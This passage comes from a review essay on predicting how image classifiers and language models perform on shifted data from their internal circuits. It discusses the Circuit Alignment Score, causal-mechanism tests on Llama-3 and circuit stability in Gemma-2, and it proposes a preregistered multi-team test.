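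For each class and each training style, the researchers find the units that affect the classifier's score for that class the most, and the connections between them. They then compare these circuits between styles with a graph similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

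CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ.

The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Suppose that, between photos and paintings, the two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 and the two horse circuits 0.6, while the mismatched pairs have similarities of 0.4 and 0.2. The score is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Components that every class uses raise both averages, so the subtraction helps control for them.

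Banerjee and colleagues calculated the score for 48 classifiers, which combined four architectures, four training objectives and three ways of preventing overfitting. They averaged it over pairs of training styles and compared the resulting ranking with the classifiers' accuracy on the style left out. They did the same with two larger datasets, Office-Home and DomainNet. The rank correlations were:

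| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on new images in the training styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The comparison with ordinary accuracy matters more than the one with CKA, because an evaluator would normally measure accuracy anyway. The CKA comparison is also hard to interpret, because the paper's main text says the researchers computed CKA on representations of the circuits, while the appendix says they used activations from the second-to-last layer.

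Two checks make the main result more credible. On PACS, circuits extracted from different images in the same style had an average dissimilarity of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different styles, so most of the measured difference between styles was not extraction noise. The correlation was also at least 0.89 among classifiers with the same training objective and at least 0.91 among those with the same architecture, so it does not merely reflect a difference between good and bad training methods.

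### From stable circuits to accuracy

Banerjee and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the score. They first argue that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every style must have stable circuits. In their proof, they consider an image that could occur in two styles. The network processes this image the same way whichever collection it comes from, so the circuits for both styles must include the path the image takes through the network.

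This requires the styles to overlap, and hardly any image is both a photo and a pencil sketch. Even where styles overlap, the common path may be a small part of each circuit. The conclusion also requires circuits for the same class to be more similar than circuits for different classes. The paper asserts this without deriving it, but circuits with different outputs can share most of their components.

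Predicting accuracy requires reasoning in the other direction, from stable circuits to correct answers. Banerjee and colleagues assume that a more accurate classifier always has a higher score and check this against their data, but they do not prove that stable circuits lead to correct answers. The correlations support their assumption as a tendency. But a classifier that recognizes fish by the fingers holding them could have very stable circuits across photos, paintings and cartoons, and still fail on a sketch of a fish in the sea. Rocha and colleagues' exactness criterion would exclude such a classifier.

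The paper does prove that the ranking by score settles down as the number of styles grows. Let m be the true difference between two classifiers' scores, σ the standard deviation of that difference between styles, and M the number of styles sampled. The probability of ranking the two classifiers in the wrong order is then at most

σ² / (M·m²).

With three styles and σ equal to m, the bound is one third. If σ is twice m, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The bound also assumes that the styles are independent random draws from the population of styles the claim is about. Dhar and colleagues' bound for behavioral tests needs the same assumption about tasks, so testing internal representations instead of behavior does not remove the sampling problem.

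### Whether the score needs data from the new style

The researchers describe their method as predicting from the trained weights alone. It uses no images from the style left out, but it needs labeled images from several other styles. With only one training style, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, which is not surprising because a test of invariance has to compare at least two conditions.

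Accuracy on the new style may also have influenced the results indirectly. Banerjee and colleagues kept 30 units per layer for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, in each case the number that gave the highest correlation with accuracy on the new style. They also justify these numbers separately, on the grounds that circuits of about this size perform nearly as well as the full network. Still, someone using the score in practice could not check where the correlation peaks.

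According to their own results, the correlation would have been 0.78 on Office-Home and probably between 0.65 and 0.70 on DomainNet if they had kept 30 units throughout. The advantage over ordinary accuracy would have been smaller, especially on DomainNet, but would not have disappeared.

The method also requires a fixed list of classes, each with its own circuit. A language model that writes a proof or a translation has no such list, so researchers would have to decide what to treat as a class.

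### Tests on language models

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct were correct. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether a price lies between two bounds. They first used distributed alignment search on familiar prompts to find where the model stores the relevant variables, such as whether the price is above the lower bound.

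For each new prompt, they transplanted such a variable into familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. They predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was right if the transplants had the expected effect on the answers to the familiar prompts. This is close to using the causal level of an invariance test as a predictor, because it checks whether the variable still has its usual role.

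The tests covered ten kinds of change, including typos, other languages and rephrased questions. Half of the answers in each test set were right. The method did better than the alternatives on eight of the ten. When the names in a sentence came from another language, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best score based on the model's confidence in its own output. When prices were in another currency, the figures were 0.856 and 0.631. But a simpler version that compared only the first few words of the output scored 0.624 there, so the higher score depended on knowing how to read the answer.

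The method was less useful where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. On ordinary MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than the method (0.810 compared with 0.785). Huang and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of subjects, since questions about law and algebra may have little in common except their multiple-choice format.

Huang and colleagues also found that features with a causal role usually predicted correctness under changed conditions better than other features. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' study of question formation because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many models, and a side effect of training can distinguish one model from another. Huang and colleagues compared different answers from one model, where it matters more whether the model used its normal mechanism for each answer.

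The method has to run the model on the new prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer but cannot forecast how well the model will do on a new kind of input. It would probably also miss consistent errors. If the model stored the wrong value and used it in the normal way, the transplant would reproduce the wrong answer and the method would predict that it was right.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured how much a model's circuits change between versions of a task. He divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, and ranked the model's connections by importance in each group. At one threshold of similarity, the groups formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum.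 The model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders.

However, stability is a good sign only when a change to the input should leave the calculation unaffected, so a researcher has to know which changes those are. Sun also gave the model Phi-1.5 logical expressions made of "true", "false" and "not", where adding brackets never changes the answer. The model used different circuits with and without brackets, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The model again used different circuits for the two forms, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

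Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same groups of problems, so the results show that the two are associated, but not that circuits can predict accuracy on untested groups. Sun also did not check whether accuracy on some groups would predict accuracy on the others as well as circuits would.

### Predictions that failed

Measures that predict performance on familiar data often do so less well when the data changes. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) examined scores that rate a network's design without training it, and found that they predicted accuracy much less well on shifted images. Banerjee and colleagues' comparison includes several measures of a trained network's complexity, which other researchers had designed to predict performance on familiar data. Two of these, sharpness and spectral complexity, had rank correlations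 of only 0.14 and −0.19 with accuracy on the unseen PACS style.

These failures show why an internal measure needs to be tested under new conditions, though they are not evidence against invariance in particular. They also make it risky to rely on one successful study, because researchers who try many measures will find some that fit their models by chance.

### A test that could settle the question

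In each of these studies, one team chose the internal measure, the new inputs and the alternatives for comparison. Even a careful team may give its own method an advantage this way. A better test would assign these choices to different teams and have everyone register their predictions beforehand.

One group would write new versions of familiar tasks, such as sums in Roman numerals, and keep the items secret. A second group would receive a description of each version and predict every model's accuracy on it from behavior alone. This group could use ability profiles, the models' confidence, error patterns and any questions they liked about published versions. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict performance on shifted data, could help them find strong alternatives.

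Two more groups would then revise these predictions with equal time and computing power. One could examine and change activations, while the other could only ask more questions. Comparing the two groups' accuracy would measure how much internal evidence adds over the same effort spent on behavioral testing. All groups would have to submit their final predictions before anyone ran a model on the secret items.

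The organizers could score each prediction by its squared error. If the behavioral group predicted 80% accuracy, the internal group revised this to 50%, and the model turned out to be 55% accurate, the error would fall from 0.0625 to 0.0025. The organizers should report separately on models with equal scores on the published versions, since behavior is least informative there. But they should also include ordinary cases, because a test made up only of models with equal scores would favor internal evidence.

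Models from the same family would have to count as one unit. If the internal group made the better prediction for 70% of model families, the organizers would need about 50 families for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is demanding but possible, since Zierahn and colleagues' personality study included models from 49 families.

If the internal group consistently did better, evaluations should include tests of invariance. If the group that only asked more questions did equally well, evaluators who want to predict performance should ask more varied questions instead. The answer may well depend on the task. Internal evidence seems most likely to help with tasks like addition, where researchers already know which variables a model should compute.
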